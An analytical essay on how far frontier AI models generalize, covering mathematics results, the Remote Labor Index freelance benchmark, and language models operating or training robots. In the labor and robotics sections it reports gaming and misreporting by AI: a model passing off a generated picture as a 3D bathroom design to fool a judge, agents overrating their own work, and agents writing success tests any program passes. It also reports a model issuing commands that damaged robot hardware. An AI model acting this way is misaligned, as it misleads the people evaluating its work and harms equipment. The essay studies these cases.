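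OpenAI does not seem to have built a separate specialist for each branch of mathematics, which makes the breadth of the results more impressive. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays the company's statement that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, and Leech and colleagues estimate that each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing on average. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

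Only 78 of the model's 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples, so it did not succeed mainly by finding exceptions. A single counterexample refutes a general statement, and a computer may find one by searching, whereas a proof must cover every case. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found a similar share across AI systems. Among the 300 most-discussed open problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those by people over the past decade. The paper also counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems as resolved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined.

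The mathematician Roman Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that his favorite technique appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a curved space with a related object from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how systems behave over long periods. Sauer's papers were presumably in the model's training data, but the model still had to identify the technique as useful for two problems where few people would have tried it.

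Using the same unusual technique in two distant branches of mathematics is what we would expect from a model with an integrated skill, and would be surprising if the model had a separate skill for each branch. The example is also a reason to update Greenblatt's 2025 judgment, at least for mathematics. Interconnects wrote the same year that there were no signs of reinforcement learning making language models far stronger than any human in a narrow domain, as it had done with Go programs. The mathematics results have made that claim out of date too.

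But these results all come from one domain, mathematics. Number theory and topology have different objects and methods, but both use proofs, which are judged by the same standard. Companies have also trained models heavily on mathematics. The results show that a model can go far beyond its training examples in a domain it has practised a great deal, but they give less reason to think it could do the same in a domain it has never practised. In the small-model experiments, too, skill at mathematics did little to improve performance on logic puzzles.

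Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in tests before their release, the models settled two open questions about black holes, produced three working electronic devices, and improved considerably on robotics evaluations. Designing a working device requires knowledge of physical components as well as reasoning. But Anthropic chose these examples to introduce a product, and as with o3 and GeoGuessr, outsiders can't tell how much targeted training contributed to each result.

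Scores on unrelated benchmarks also tend to rise together. Epoch AI can therefore combine many of them into a single Capabilities Index, and a model near the top on coding is usually near the top on science. Transfer between fields could explain this, but so could the way the top models are trained, which tends to involve the most computing power, the best data and tasks from the most fields. Any of these would raise many scores at once, even if practice in one field did nothing for the others.

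The same confusion arises with people. If a brilliant chess player learns Spanish quickly, chess may have helped, or the player may just be clever. To tell whether chess helped, we would need to know how quickly the same person would have learned Spanish without it. The small-model experiments make that comparison for AI.

### Unevenness in paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests models on a much wider range of work than mathematics. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, floor plans, jewelry designs and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that each project includes a brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept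 the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Scale Labs keeps 230 of the projects private so that AI companies can't train on them, though the companies could still buy similar ones.

In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The later scores in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and, for the newest models, from Anthropic.

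| Agent or model | Projects at professional standard | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | – |

Some of the early improvement came from changes in the test conditions. By the time of Fable 5, agents had up to 24 hours for each project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. These changes probably helped, but a sixteenfold rise in about a year is too large to attribute to them alone.

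Models of Fable 5.2's generation have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet Fable 5.2 still falls short on almost three in five of the index's projects. Its abilities are very uneven. Comparing a model with one person is a little unfair, because someone who could do research in number theory might also be bad at animation. But the index covers ordinary freelance work, and a model has been trained on far more text about each of these trades than any freelancer has read.

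Task length does not explain this unevenness. METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can reliably complete. This measure assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety considers the assumption accurate in specific domains such as coding, but found that on the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. The models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

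This is evidence against one of Eli Lifland's reasons for expecting transfer, that long-horizon agency carries over from one difficult job to another. If agency were the main thing models lacked, they should do worst on the longest projects. Instead, success seems to depend on something more particular to each project, such as whether the model can hear a melody or follow the action on a screen. But the analysis covers models that failed at least 84% of the time, and length may begin to matter once models can do more of the short projects.

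Checking the work is also hard for AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened each project's files and compared the two versions. After adjustment to match human grades for older models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and the humans 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture made with an image generator. To notice the trick, a judge has to open the 3D model and look at its shape, and agents are still bad at operating the software this requires.

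If this judge supplied the rewards in training, it would reward a model for attractive pictures of bathrooms the model had not designed. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof checker can reject every wrong step. This difference could explain much of the gap between the two fields, even if models understood both equally well.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite expert reviewers' rejection of research papers written by frontier agents. Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work also support this view, since no model met the standard for employees.

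It is less clear that the gap is growing. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge open-ended freelance projects, the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about the same period as the breakthroughs in mathematics. But freelance projects come with a brief describing what the client wants, whereas researchers often have to decide what is worth doing. Kapoor and colleagues may therefore be right about research but wrong about much other work without a checkable answer. They plan to repeat their tests regularly with better models, which should show whether research is an exception or models will just take longer to improve at it.

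### How companies add a missing skill

The newsletter Interconnects argues that models improve in so many fields because researchers focus on each one, and that they seldom solve a domain by accident. Generalization does happen, as when a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples used to train the Tülu 3 models also improved their mathematics and reasoning. But the newsletter calls this a lucky find that a company could not plan around.

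The usual way to train a particular skill is to build a training environment, which consists of a set of tasks, the software the model may use, and a way to score its attempts. Suppose a model keeps breaking formulas when it edits large spreadsheets. An engineer collects or generates spreadsheets, writes editing tasks for them, and writes a program that recalculates every formula and checks the results against the correct ones. The model then practises on these tasks, and the engineer tests it on spreadsheets it has not seen. Mechanize, a company that makes such environments, describes one engineer spending about a week on an environment for a single failure observed in a model.

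Taken alone, the practice of building environments for particular skills is little evidence that models generalise badly rather than fairly well, even though a person who had mastered number theory would not need a special course in spreadsheets. Fixing one failure this way takes one engineer a week, so fixing a thousand would keep 20 engineers busy for a year. That is very little for a company whose model may edit millions of spreadsheets. The company would probably build the environments even if the next model were likely to pick up half of the skills by itself, because waiting could cost more.

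To find out which it is, a company could list 200 unrelated failures, train the model in environments built for a random 100 of them, and retest it on all 200. If nearly all the improvement were in the 100 it had practised, generalization would be weak. If half of the other failures also disappeared, each environment would be teaching something more general, and the company would need fewer of them over time. For a fair comparison, the company would also need to test a copy of the model that received the same amount of ordinary training instead. Companies could run this experiment cheaply and may well have done so, but they may have kept the results private because they would be valuable to competitors.

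The number of attempts a model needs to learn spreadsheets would also help show whether its skills are integrated. A model with integrated skills should need only a little practice because it already knows what formulas are for. A model that needed hundreds of thousands of attempts would be acquiring something closer to an attached skill, even if it ended up just as good.

The evidence suggests that frontier models generalize widely within domains where they have trained, less well outside them, and better than they did in 2025. The sharp rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index could come from better generalization, training in many new environments, or both. The explanation may not matter much to the forecast for desk work. If adding a missing skill takes a week of engineering that an AI can do, an AI that is superhuman at AI research could fill most gaps soon after somebody noticed them,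 even with hardly any transfer between domains.

That reasoning depends on the low price, which is possible because a spreadsheet exists entirely inside a computer. An environment for folding shirts needs either a realistic cloth simulator or real robots with someone to straighten the shirt after each attempt. Scoring is also harder, as Sunday's use of two annotators for each fold illustrates. Interconnects describes two more problems that a spreadsheet does not have. Different machines take different kinds of commands, so developers must either translate every movement into language or change the model to produce new kinds of output. Machines and their surroundings also change over time, so a model may need regular retraining just to maintain its performance.

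## General-purpose models operating robots directly

A company would not have to build a training environment for folding shirts if its model could steer a robot the way people do by remote control. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even a superintelligent AI would not solve robotics overnight, because it would still have to test its algorithms and hardware in the physical world. A reader replied in the comments that it would be easier for AIs to pilot existing robots, since people become fairly good at operating an unfamiliar robot from a distance "after hours not years of practice". If an intelligence explosion produced AIs that were better than people at this, they could operate those robots without doing robotics research first.

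The conclusion is partly true by definition, because the reader adds that an intelligence explosion that didn't give AIs this ability would not have been a true one. That leaves open whether an AI that surpassed people only at AI research would have the ability. The "hours" also don't include the years a human operator has already spent handling things. Someone using a controller for the first time already knows that a sleeve will trail behind the hand that lifts it. An AI would need to have learned this from text, pictures and video.

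The argument also depends on three premises about the task. The AI must see well enough to tell where the sleeve is and whether the gripper is holding it. It must respond before the cloth slips or the robot falls over. The robot's body must be able to do the task when a skilled person controls it.

The premise that the robot's body is capable enough holds for shirts, since Memo folds them, but it is less certain for manual work in general. The reader remembers an old video of a remotely steered robot folding sheets and clearing a table. But if today's robots were physically capable of most manual jobs, companies could hire people in low-wage countries to steer them, and few do. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant leans toward the view that robots' cognitive abilities limit them more than their bodies do, but notes that roboticists disagree about hands and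 touch.

### People and models with the same controls

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) compared six language models with three people, which is almost exactly the comparison the argument calls for. All of them had the same tools for steering a small wheeled robot, such as driving, turning, taking photos and reading a map. The robot had no arms, so the test measured planning and common sense rather than grasping. To deliver butter, the operator had to find the packages, work out which one held the butter, notice if the recipient had moved, wait until the recipient confirmed the pickup, and plan a route in stages of no more than four meters. A final task combined these steps.

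The people had not seen the building or the tasks before, and they completed 95% of the tasks on average. The best of the October 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%. No model detected that the recipient had gone, though the people noticed every time. The models also kept choosing destinations in a straight line toward the goal, without accounting for walls. Each model tried each task only five times, so the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the gap between people and models is too large to be due to chance.

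Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how well models can get an unfamiliar robot working. Eight employees with little robotics experience tried to make robot dogs retrieve beach balls, four with Claude's help and four without. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors, which Claude Opus 4.1 had been unable to do alone.

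By June 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, needed hardly any help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports on a second phase in which a researcher plugged in a laptop, entered a prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 finished four tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds. The same tasks had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes. But they were mostly programming tasks. Opus 4.7 could move the robot behind the ball and knock it, but not precisely enough to bring it back.

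After some practice, people using a handheld controller had managed to nudge the ball to where it needed to go, because they could see it drift off course and correct the next push. The employees who tried to write a program to do this failed, as Opus 4.7 did, although a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded. Opus 4.7 was much faster than people at getting the robot ready to use, but worse at using it.

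Ilie and colleagues add that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills, and they attribute the improvement to more general scaling. Their account is useful evidence that some robotics skill can appear without targeted training because it comes from inside the company, although Anthropic has an interest in how its models look.

### How a language model moves an arm

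The simplest way to connect a language model to a robot is to let it call functions, much as it would call a calculator. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, did this with nine models and a real two-armed robot. One of the tasks was to stack bowls, and each control cycle had four steps:

1. The software sends the model the latest images from three cameras, one overhead and one on each wrist, with readings from the arms and grippers.
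2. The model replies with seven numbers for each arm. Three set the gripper's position, three its angle, and one how far it opens.
3. The software shortens any move that is too large and calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper in the right place.
4. The arm moves, and the software adds the new observations to the model's record of the attempt.

The cycle repeats until the model stops, a fault occurs, or it has used up its 40 actions.

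The bowls were hard to handle because the robot had no sense of touch. They were too wide to grip whole, so the gripper had to pinch one thin side, which gave almost the same reading as closing on nothing. To check whether it held the bowl, the model had to use another action to lift the gripper and look. Stronger models consistently did this. Weaker ones often misread the gripper and wasted actions trying to grasp bowls they already held.

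Delay causes trouble even when nothing on the table is moving. Gemini 4 Argon reasoned for so long between actions that it sometimes left an arm stretched out until the motors overheated, which ended the trial. Delay is a much bigger problem for legged robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate that real-time control of the ones they tested takes about 83 commands a second, while a model that answers without reasoning first gives one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. That is 200 to 400 times too slow, so they paused the simulator while each model worked out its next command.

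A model can avoid much of the delay by writing a control program. The program reads the sensors and reacts many times a second, while the model only checks the results and revises the code. In the simulator, programs by several Claude models kept a robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, about the length of the test. But a fixed program can respond only to situations its author anticipated. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets an AI agent inspect the scene and rewrite its programs throughout a task.

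### A towel in 51 minutes

In tests published in July 2026, Berman and colleagues had general-purpose models control a robot arm in 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose every movement, their success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, although newer models usually got further before they failed.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better in September. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, while the best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard averaged 19.3%. The comparison may favor Astra because it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the policies did not. Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robot arms, but stopped after 33 recorded trials because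 it repeatedly gave unsafe commands that damaged the hardware.

Jia and colleagues had much more success with real robot arms. Their agent, also based on Astra, succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight setups, which included assembling parts, turning dice to a given number and throwing objects at a target. It could write programs and use a depth camera, which measures distance. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra no depth measurements, which may explain some of the difference.

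The agent also folded towels with two arms after watching a video of a person doing it. It succeeded in all five attempts when it could fold one end at a time, and in three of five when it had to fold both ends at once. The one-at-a-time method took 51 minutes on average and cost $24. This is roughly the kind of direct operation the reader had in mind, though Memo typically folds a garment about 23 times as fast.

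The agent spent most of its time in these experiments reasoning. In one 48.6-minute assembly run, reasoning took 68% of the time and robot movements 24%. When Jia and colleagues let the agent submit several steps at once and reuse its measurements, the average time for that task fell from 37 minutes to under 8. They did not try this faster version on towels.

Leet and colleagues compared more models, with 20 attempts at each of six tasks. The best score was 48.4%, which measures partial progress, not the share of tasks completed. In the hardest task, standing up two bottles, the models' best configurations got one bottle upright in 6 of 180 trials. GPT-6 Astra graded the video of every trial, including its own, which is a weakness of the study.

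The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October. It can double only about once more because it can't exceed 100%, and a model could reach 100% on these tasks while still being much slower than a specialized robot. The highest speed rose from 12 to 54 completed steps an hour in less than two months, though the fastest configuration cost $4.51 per step.

The use of general-purpose models to operate robots could spread quickly even if the models are slow. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) compares the model to a puppeteer that can control any robot with an internet connection. The owner would need to give the model access to the robot's sensors and motors, but would not need to install new hardware or train a policy for that machine. Isola, a researcher at MIT, expects dedicated systems to perform far better for now and considers delay and reliability the main remaining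 limits.

### Why newer models are better operators

*VIA* (2026) connected ordinary coding agents to robots and found that success depended heavily on which model ran the agent. Most of the other tests show the same pattern.

| Test | Scores, from lower to higher | Does the score rise with general ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharrock and colleagues, errands with a wheeled robot | Llama 4 Maverick 7%, GPT-5 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 40% | Only loosely |
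| Berman and colleagues, combined score for several robots | Claude Opus 4 0.115, Claude Mythos Preview 0.389 | Yes, but unevenly across tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulated arms | GPT-5.5 0.9%, GPT-6 Astra 22.5% | Yes, with a sudden jump |
| Jia and colleagues, assembling two pairs of parts | GPT-5.6 Terra 1 of 5, GPT-5.6 Sol 5 of 5, GPT-6 Astra 5 of 5 | Yes, until the task becomes too easy |
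| *VIA*, handling objects | GPT-5.6 Terra 38%, GPT-5.6 Sol 73%, GPT-6 Astra 100% | Yes |
| Leet and colleagues, steps completed per hour with real arms | GPT-5.6 Sol 12, GPT-6 Astra 54 | Yes, though some strong models are slow |

These results suggest that as companies improve their models in general, the models also get better at operating robots. They do not show that practice at AI research would have the same effect, because newer models are also better at interpreting images and may have been trained on tasks similar to robotics.

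Berman and colleagues found that more reasoning made little difference for most models. They attribute the gains between generations to other skills, such as vision, numerical consistency and understanding of three-dimensional space. Older Claude models did better when a written description replaced the camera image, but newer ones did slightly worse, so the newer ones were getting useful information from the image that the description left out. They still had difficulty judging position. When Mythos Preview could place a cursor on the image and read the distance to that point, its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

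This is a problem for the argument when the AI is superhuman only at research, because research gives it little practice judging how far a gripper is from a sleeve. Its coding skill would help, since a model can write a program to calculate positions from a depth camera, as Astra did for Jia and colleagues. That skill would help less when the camera can't see what the gripper is touching.

The jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra might also have come from robot training that OpenAI has not described. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), Astra's success rate fell by 23 percentage points, to 20%, when it had to set each joint's angle itself. The paper concludes that learned knowledge of robot actions is not the main source of Astra's skill. This makes heavy training on joint commands unlikely, but OpenAI could still have trained Astra on spatial problems or on choosing gripper positions.

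Models can also learn from practice, as human operators do, but so far mostly over short periods. Berman and colleagues had models plan a robot's whole route from a map, with no camera to help correct mistakes. Mythos Preview did well on an easy course after one practice run, but never succeeded on a harder one, even after 20. Jia and colleagues let their agent save notes and programs between attempts, and with the fifth version of these notes it built a block pyramid 18% faster than with the first. They also gave Astra's notes to GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, which then succeeded more often at assembling parts. Human operators can't pass on what they learn from practice so easily, so AI operators might need less practice in total even if each one learns more slowly.

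### What web data adds to a robot policy

The other technical approach is the vision-language-action model, which builds general knowledge into the robot policy. This approach tests whether knowledge from the web carries over to movement, though it is not strictly direct operation because the policy has been trained on robot data.

The policy takes in camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and outputs the next short run of movements. The robot carries them out, and the policy takes in new images. Delay is less of a problem because the part that controls the motors can be small and fast. In Helix, a system from the robotics company Figure, a slow vision-language model guides another network that runs 200 times a second.

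Missing touch data remains a problem. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* explains that these policies work best when each image contains everything needed for the next decision, and do badly on tasks that require even a very short memory. A gripper closing on a cuff may hide the cloth from the camera, leaving the policy with neither a view of the cloth nor a reliable memory of where it was. A touch sensor could detect the cloth slipping.

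Google DeepMind's RT-2 showed in 2023 that knowledge from web images and text could transfer to robot control. The benefit is clearest with new objects and instructions. A policy whose robot data includes only shirts may still recognize a kimono from pictures, but it has not learned the movements for folding one. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) notes that the scale and diversity of the robot data limit how far such policies generalize.

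Training on robot data can also damage the knowledge a model gained from the web. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) reports that such training often weakens the original network's general reasoning about images and language. This may explain why π0.5, a 2025 policy from Physical Intelligence, had a success rate of only 1.7% on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks, compared with 14.7% on long tasks. Butter-Bench results hint at the same problem, though less strongly. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a version of Gemini with extra training for reasoning about the physical world, scored 27%, while the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40%. Google DeepMind did not specify which Gemini 2.5 model it started from, so the comparison may not be fair.

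General-purpose models and robot policies have nearly opposite strengths. Astra succeeded in 31% of the open-ended RoboDojo tasks, compared with about 4% for the best robot policy. It could arrange blocks to make the largest number or solve an equation, which takes understanding but only simple movements. On tasks that needed precision, Astra succeeded 4% of the time and the best policy 20%. Astra failed all 50 attempts at a mahjong task, although in one it picked the tile that matched its opponent's play. A trained robot policy completed the task 90% of the time.

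A general-purpose model may therefore be able to fold a shirt slowly on a table, since it can work out each movement from geometry and check the result. Catching a shirt as it slides off the table would require a fast response and a good sense of how cloth behaves, so a policy trained on the right robot data has the advantage there.

Developers can combine the two approaches by having a language model supervise a robot policy, but the model must be able to tell when to intervene. Berman and colleagues let models accept, change or replace the movements proposed by a policy called MolmoAct. On familiar tasks, every model did worse than MolmoAct alone because the models overrode good proposals. Three other tasks gave MolmoAct new instructions in familiar scenes, and it could not complete any of them alone. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a significant portion of attempts at these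 tasks. So a strong general-purpose model could supply the understanding of new instructions that MolmoAct lacked, though the familiar scenes make this a weak test of new movements.

A model that operates a robot slowly can also provide training data for a faster policy. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) has a frontier model carry out tasks and records its movements as demonstrations. If a policy could learn from the first few hundred towels, the frontier model would not have to spend 51 minutes on every one.

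## AI agents that build and train robot skills

A model that needs 51 minutes to fold a towel may still be able to build a policy that folds one quickly. The model's slowness matters only while it is building the policy, because the finished policy runs without it. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) describes the work the model would take over. For each new application, engineers have to assemble software for seeing, grasping, planning movements and recovering from mistakes. Building a simulator to test this software also takes a lot of labor.

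Language models started with a small part of this work, writing reward functions. In reinforcement learning for robots, a reward function is the formula that scores each attempt. A good one gives credit for partial progress, such as touching a drawer's handle before pulling it. The 2023 system Eureka used a language model to write them. According to *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the model proposed a reward function, a simulated robot trained on it, and the model then revised the function after reading the training statistics. The simulator could run thousands of attempts a minute, so a bad reward function wasted little time. People still chose the task and supplied the simulated robot and the training algorithm.

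In a successor to Eureka, the language model also chose how much to vary the simulator's physics, to make the skill more likely to work on a real robot. But the model made all its revisions before anyone tested the policy on hardware, so the test results did not inform them.

### Experiments on real robots

Xiao and colleagues, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, had agents run the whole process on real robots. They built eight identical stations, each with two arms, cameras, a single-GPU workstation and a coding agent. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6. Their tasks were to push a T-shaped block into position (a standard test called Push-T), put pins into 4-millimeter holes, plug a graphics card into a motherboard, and cut the tail off a zip tie.

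In the first stage, the agents prepared each task so that a robot could practise it with nobody present. They wrote routines that put the objects back after each attempt and programs that checked whether the attempt had succeeded. A person recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the checking program had to be. One such program checks whether a zip tie's strap has gone through its head. It compares two camera views, because one view can be misleading, and returns a result in under 150 milliseconds.

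People reviewed this work. The agents could not change the finished tests, which prevented them from raising their scores by making the tests easier. The reset routines put the robot at the start of the hardest step, for example with a pin already above its hole, so the policies practised that step more than the whole job.

In the second stage, the agents worked without people. Each one read papers, proposed a change, edited the training code, trained a policy, ran it on the robot and studied the recordings. The agents shared their code through Git, a system for tracking changes to software, and copied whatever had worked at other stations. For the pins, they had to keep going until the robot succeeded 50 times in a row.

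A few ideas produced most of the progress. In one run on the pins, the largest gain that Xiao and colleagues highlight was 10.8 percentage points. It came from a training term that keeps the policy close to the behavior in its example data, much as the KL term does in language-model training. Changing the batch size, the number of examples in each training step, added 0.9 points. An AI researcher would recognize both as ordinary methods.

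With one agent and one robot, Push-T took about five hours and the pins more than an hour and a half. With eight of each, Push-T took about two hours and the pins about 40 minutes, so the work went only about two and a half times as fast. The agents spent more time reading one another's results, and each robot was idle for longer. The number of tokens needed for a successful policy also rose much faster than the time fell. Xiao and colleagues report token use but not its cost in dollars.

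They report 99% success on Push-T, the pins and the zip tie, but only "a high success rate" for the graphics card. They also count a task as a success if the robot completes it within a fixed number of retries, which they set at eight. If eight attempts were independent, a policy that worked only 44% of the time would reach the same figure, since

1 − (1 − 0.44)^8 ≈ 0.99

The attempts are not independent, because the policy can adjust based on its observations of a failed attempt. Xiao and colleagues reasonably treat recovering from failed attempts as part of the skill, but a robot that often needs several tries will be slow.

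The agents also had much more trouble with real robots than with the simulator. All three solved a simulated version of Push-T by writing control rules, but two of them failed on the physical version, where friction and contact vary from one attempt to the next. For the later tasks, Xiao and colleagues encouraged the agents to combine such rules with trained networks.

### Programs that run without the agent

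Instead of training a network, an agent can write the robot's control program. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *GaP*, call their version of this Graph-as-Policy. The program is a graph, a set of connected steps such as "find the object", "plan a grasp" and "move the arm", in which each step passes its results to the next. One agent divides the task into parts, other agents build a piece of the graph for each part, and the first agent connects the pieces. The agents then run the graph in a simulator and revise it to raise

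w₁ × success + w₂ × (success rate / cycle time)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much reliability counts against speed. When the score stops rising, the graph goes to the robot. No language model has to be running while the robot works, so the long pauses of direct operation disappear.

Graph-as-Policy is for jobs that a robot repeats with some variation, such as packing groceries of different shapes. Chen, Xie and colleagues assume that the robot, its sensors and its surroundings stay fixed, and that people supply 3D models of the objects and the range of positions the objects might start in. The agents get a library of 51 ready-made skills. Even so, coding agents sometimes invent skills that do not exist or write success tests that any program would pass, so the method separates building a graph from testing it.

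In November 2026 Berkeley described a trial in which the agents had less to start with. *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026) reports that researchers gave OpenAI's Astra access to a simulator and a video of a real robot wiping ink off a metal rod with a sponge. In less than an hour, Astra built a simulation that reproduced the scene, including how the sponge deforms under pressure. It then used Graph-as-Policy to write a control program and improve it in the simulation, and the program worked on the real robot. *Onderzoekers testen robotcode met AI-agents in simulaties* (WATTBA, 2026) also reports a successful trial on a real robot.

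In one test, the robot knocked the rod over because the program had misjudged its weight. The researchers gave Astra a video of the failure, and Astra corrected the simulation, changed the program and tested it again. This is closer to research than anything Eureka did, because the model used real-world evidence to find an error in its own simulator. But it is a single example, and the researchers chose the video.

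Ambi Robotics, a US company whose robots sort parcels, has also used the method commercially to analyse sorting data and update how its robots behave. According to 张, each updated robot sorts more than 15,000 extra parcels a year, or about 41 a day, and the update is running on about 30% of the company's US fleet. These robots could already sort parcels, so the figures are evidence that agents can improve an existing skill, but only weak evidence that they can create a new one.

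Jia and colleagues had worse results with Graph-as-Policy when they compared it with their own method, in which Astra operates the robot directly. The graphs failed to complete the real-robot tasks because they had few ways to recover from an error, so an error would end the run. Jia and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, and some of their tasks required precise assembly. Still, a finished program can recover only in the ways its author thought to include, while an agent that is still in control can improvise.

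*TAMPAgent* (2026) tested Graph-as-Policy on a mobile robot and describes another way construction can fail. The agent had one all-purpose graph built that looked at the scene, carried out whatever action the agent named, and looked again. In the episodes inspected, the agent ran this graph once for every action, up to 179 times in one episode. The plan for the task stayed in the agent's conversation, so the agent was directing the robot one action at a time and had built almost nothing that could work without it.

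*ρ Robotics Harness Optimization* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues) describes a coding agent that rewrites a control program in simulation, with no human demonstrations, until the program can solve the task on its own. The finished programs scored 70% with no further corrections from a language model.

### Training data from one video

A network can learn movements that are hard to write down as rules, but it needs many demonstrations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DexAgent*, had an agent produce them from a single video of a person doing the task. The agent works in four stages:

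1. It identifies the objects in the video, notes how they behave (a drawer slides, a rope bends), and divides the task into short steps.
2. It builds simulated copies of the objects and tests them, for example by checking that the drawer slides only in the right direction.
3. It works out how a robot hand could do each step, and tests each grip by lifting and shaking the simulated object.
4. It changes the starting positions, adapts the movements to each new arrangement, and renders the results to look like real camera images.

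For the tests on physical robots, this process turned each video into 500 simulated demonstrations. Wang and colleagues used them to fine-tune π0.5 and ran ten trials on each of 11 tasks. The robot succeeded in 70 of the 110 trials (63.6%). With the best competing method, SPIDER, it succeeded in 18.2%. It succeeded in 16.4% when GPT-6 Astra had to produce the original movements without DexAgent's four-stage process, even though the data then went through the same augmentation and training.

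Success ranged from 90% for placing a cup to 40% for drawing and for using a pipette. The robot also tied a knot in a rope in five of ten trials, while every other method scored zero on that task. With only ten trials, a robot that succeeds five times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. DexAgent's advantage over the other methods is much clearer than its success rate on any one task.

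The agent keeps the tools it writes. When Wang and colleagues gave it 100 videos from an existing collection, the first took 4.3 hours to turn into a verified simulated demonstration. Later ones took about 2.2 hours when the agent could reuse its tools, and 13 minutes when it could also reuse the simulated objects. By the 78th video, its library had 85 skills and 168 tests. However, an undetected mistake in one tool can spread to every later task that uses it. Some movements that depend on applying the right force passed the simulated tests but failed on the robot.

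### What people still supplied

All of these agents started with more than a robot and a request. The table includes *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compares how well different models build robot programs in simulation.

| Work | Task and success test | Models and software | Examples and other information | Hardware and safety |
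|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Task description, required accuracy of the test, review of the agents' tests | Coding models, basic training code, tools for detecting objects and planning movements | A few minutes of recorded successes and failures | Eight two-armed stations, limits on movement and grip force |
| Chen, Xie and colleagues | Task description, formula for success and speed | Coding models, 51 skills, simulation software | 3D models of the objects and their possible starting positions | A fixed workspace with known sensors |
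| Wang and colleagues | Task description | An AI model, π0.5, simulators, a basic set of skills | One video of a person for each task | Two arms with multi-fingered hands, three cameras, a fixed starting pose |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | Nine simulated tasks with success tests | Coding models, 30 general skills, experts' code for some of the tasks | Detailed reports on each failed attempt | Simulated robots only |

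ENPIRE's training software also mixes in demonstrations that people record by steering the arms.

An AI could replace some of these inputs more easily than others. A model that is superhuman at AI research could presumably write better training code and simulation software, and probably the task descriptions too. It couldn't produce the eight robot stations by writing code, and somebody has to decide what counts as a good result before any agent can test for it.

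The safety limits may become more important as agents become more independent. In ENPIRE, grip force is capped so that the gripper stalls on a misaligned pin instead of breaking something. Zhang and colleagues had to stop their trials of Astra because its commands damaged the robots, so an agent running eight stations overnight would need limits it couldn't switch off.

### Whether better models build better robots

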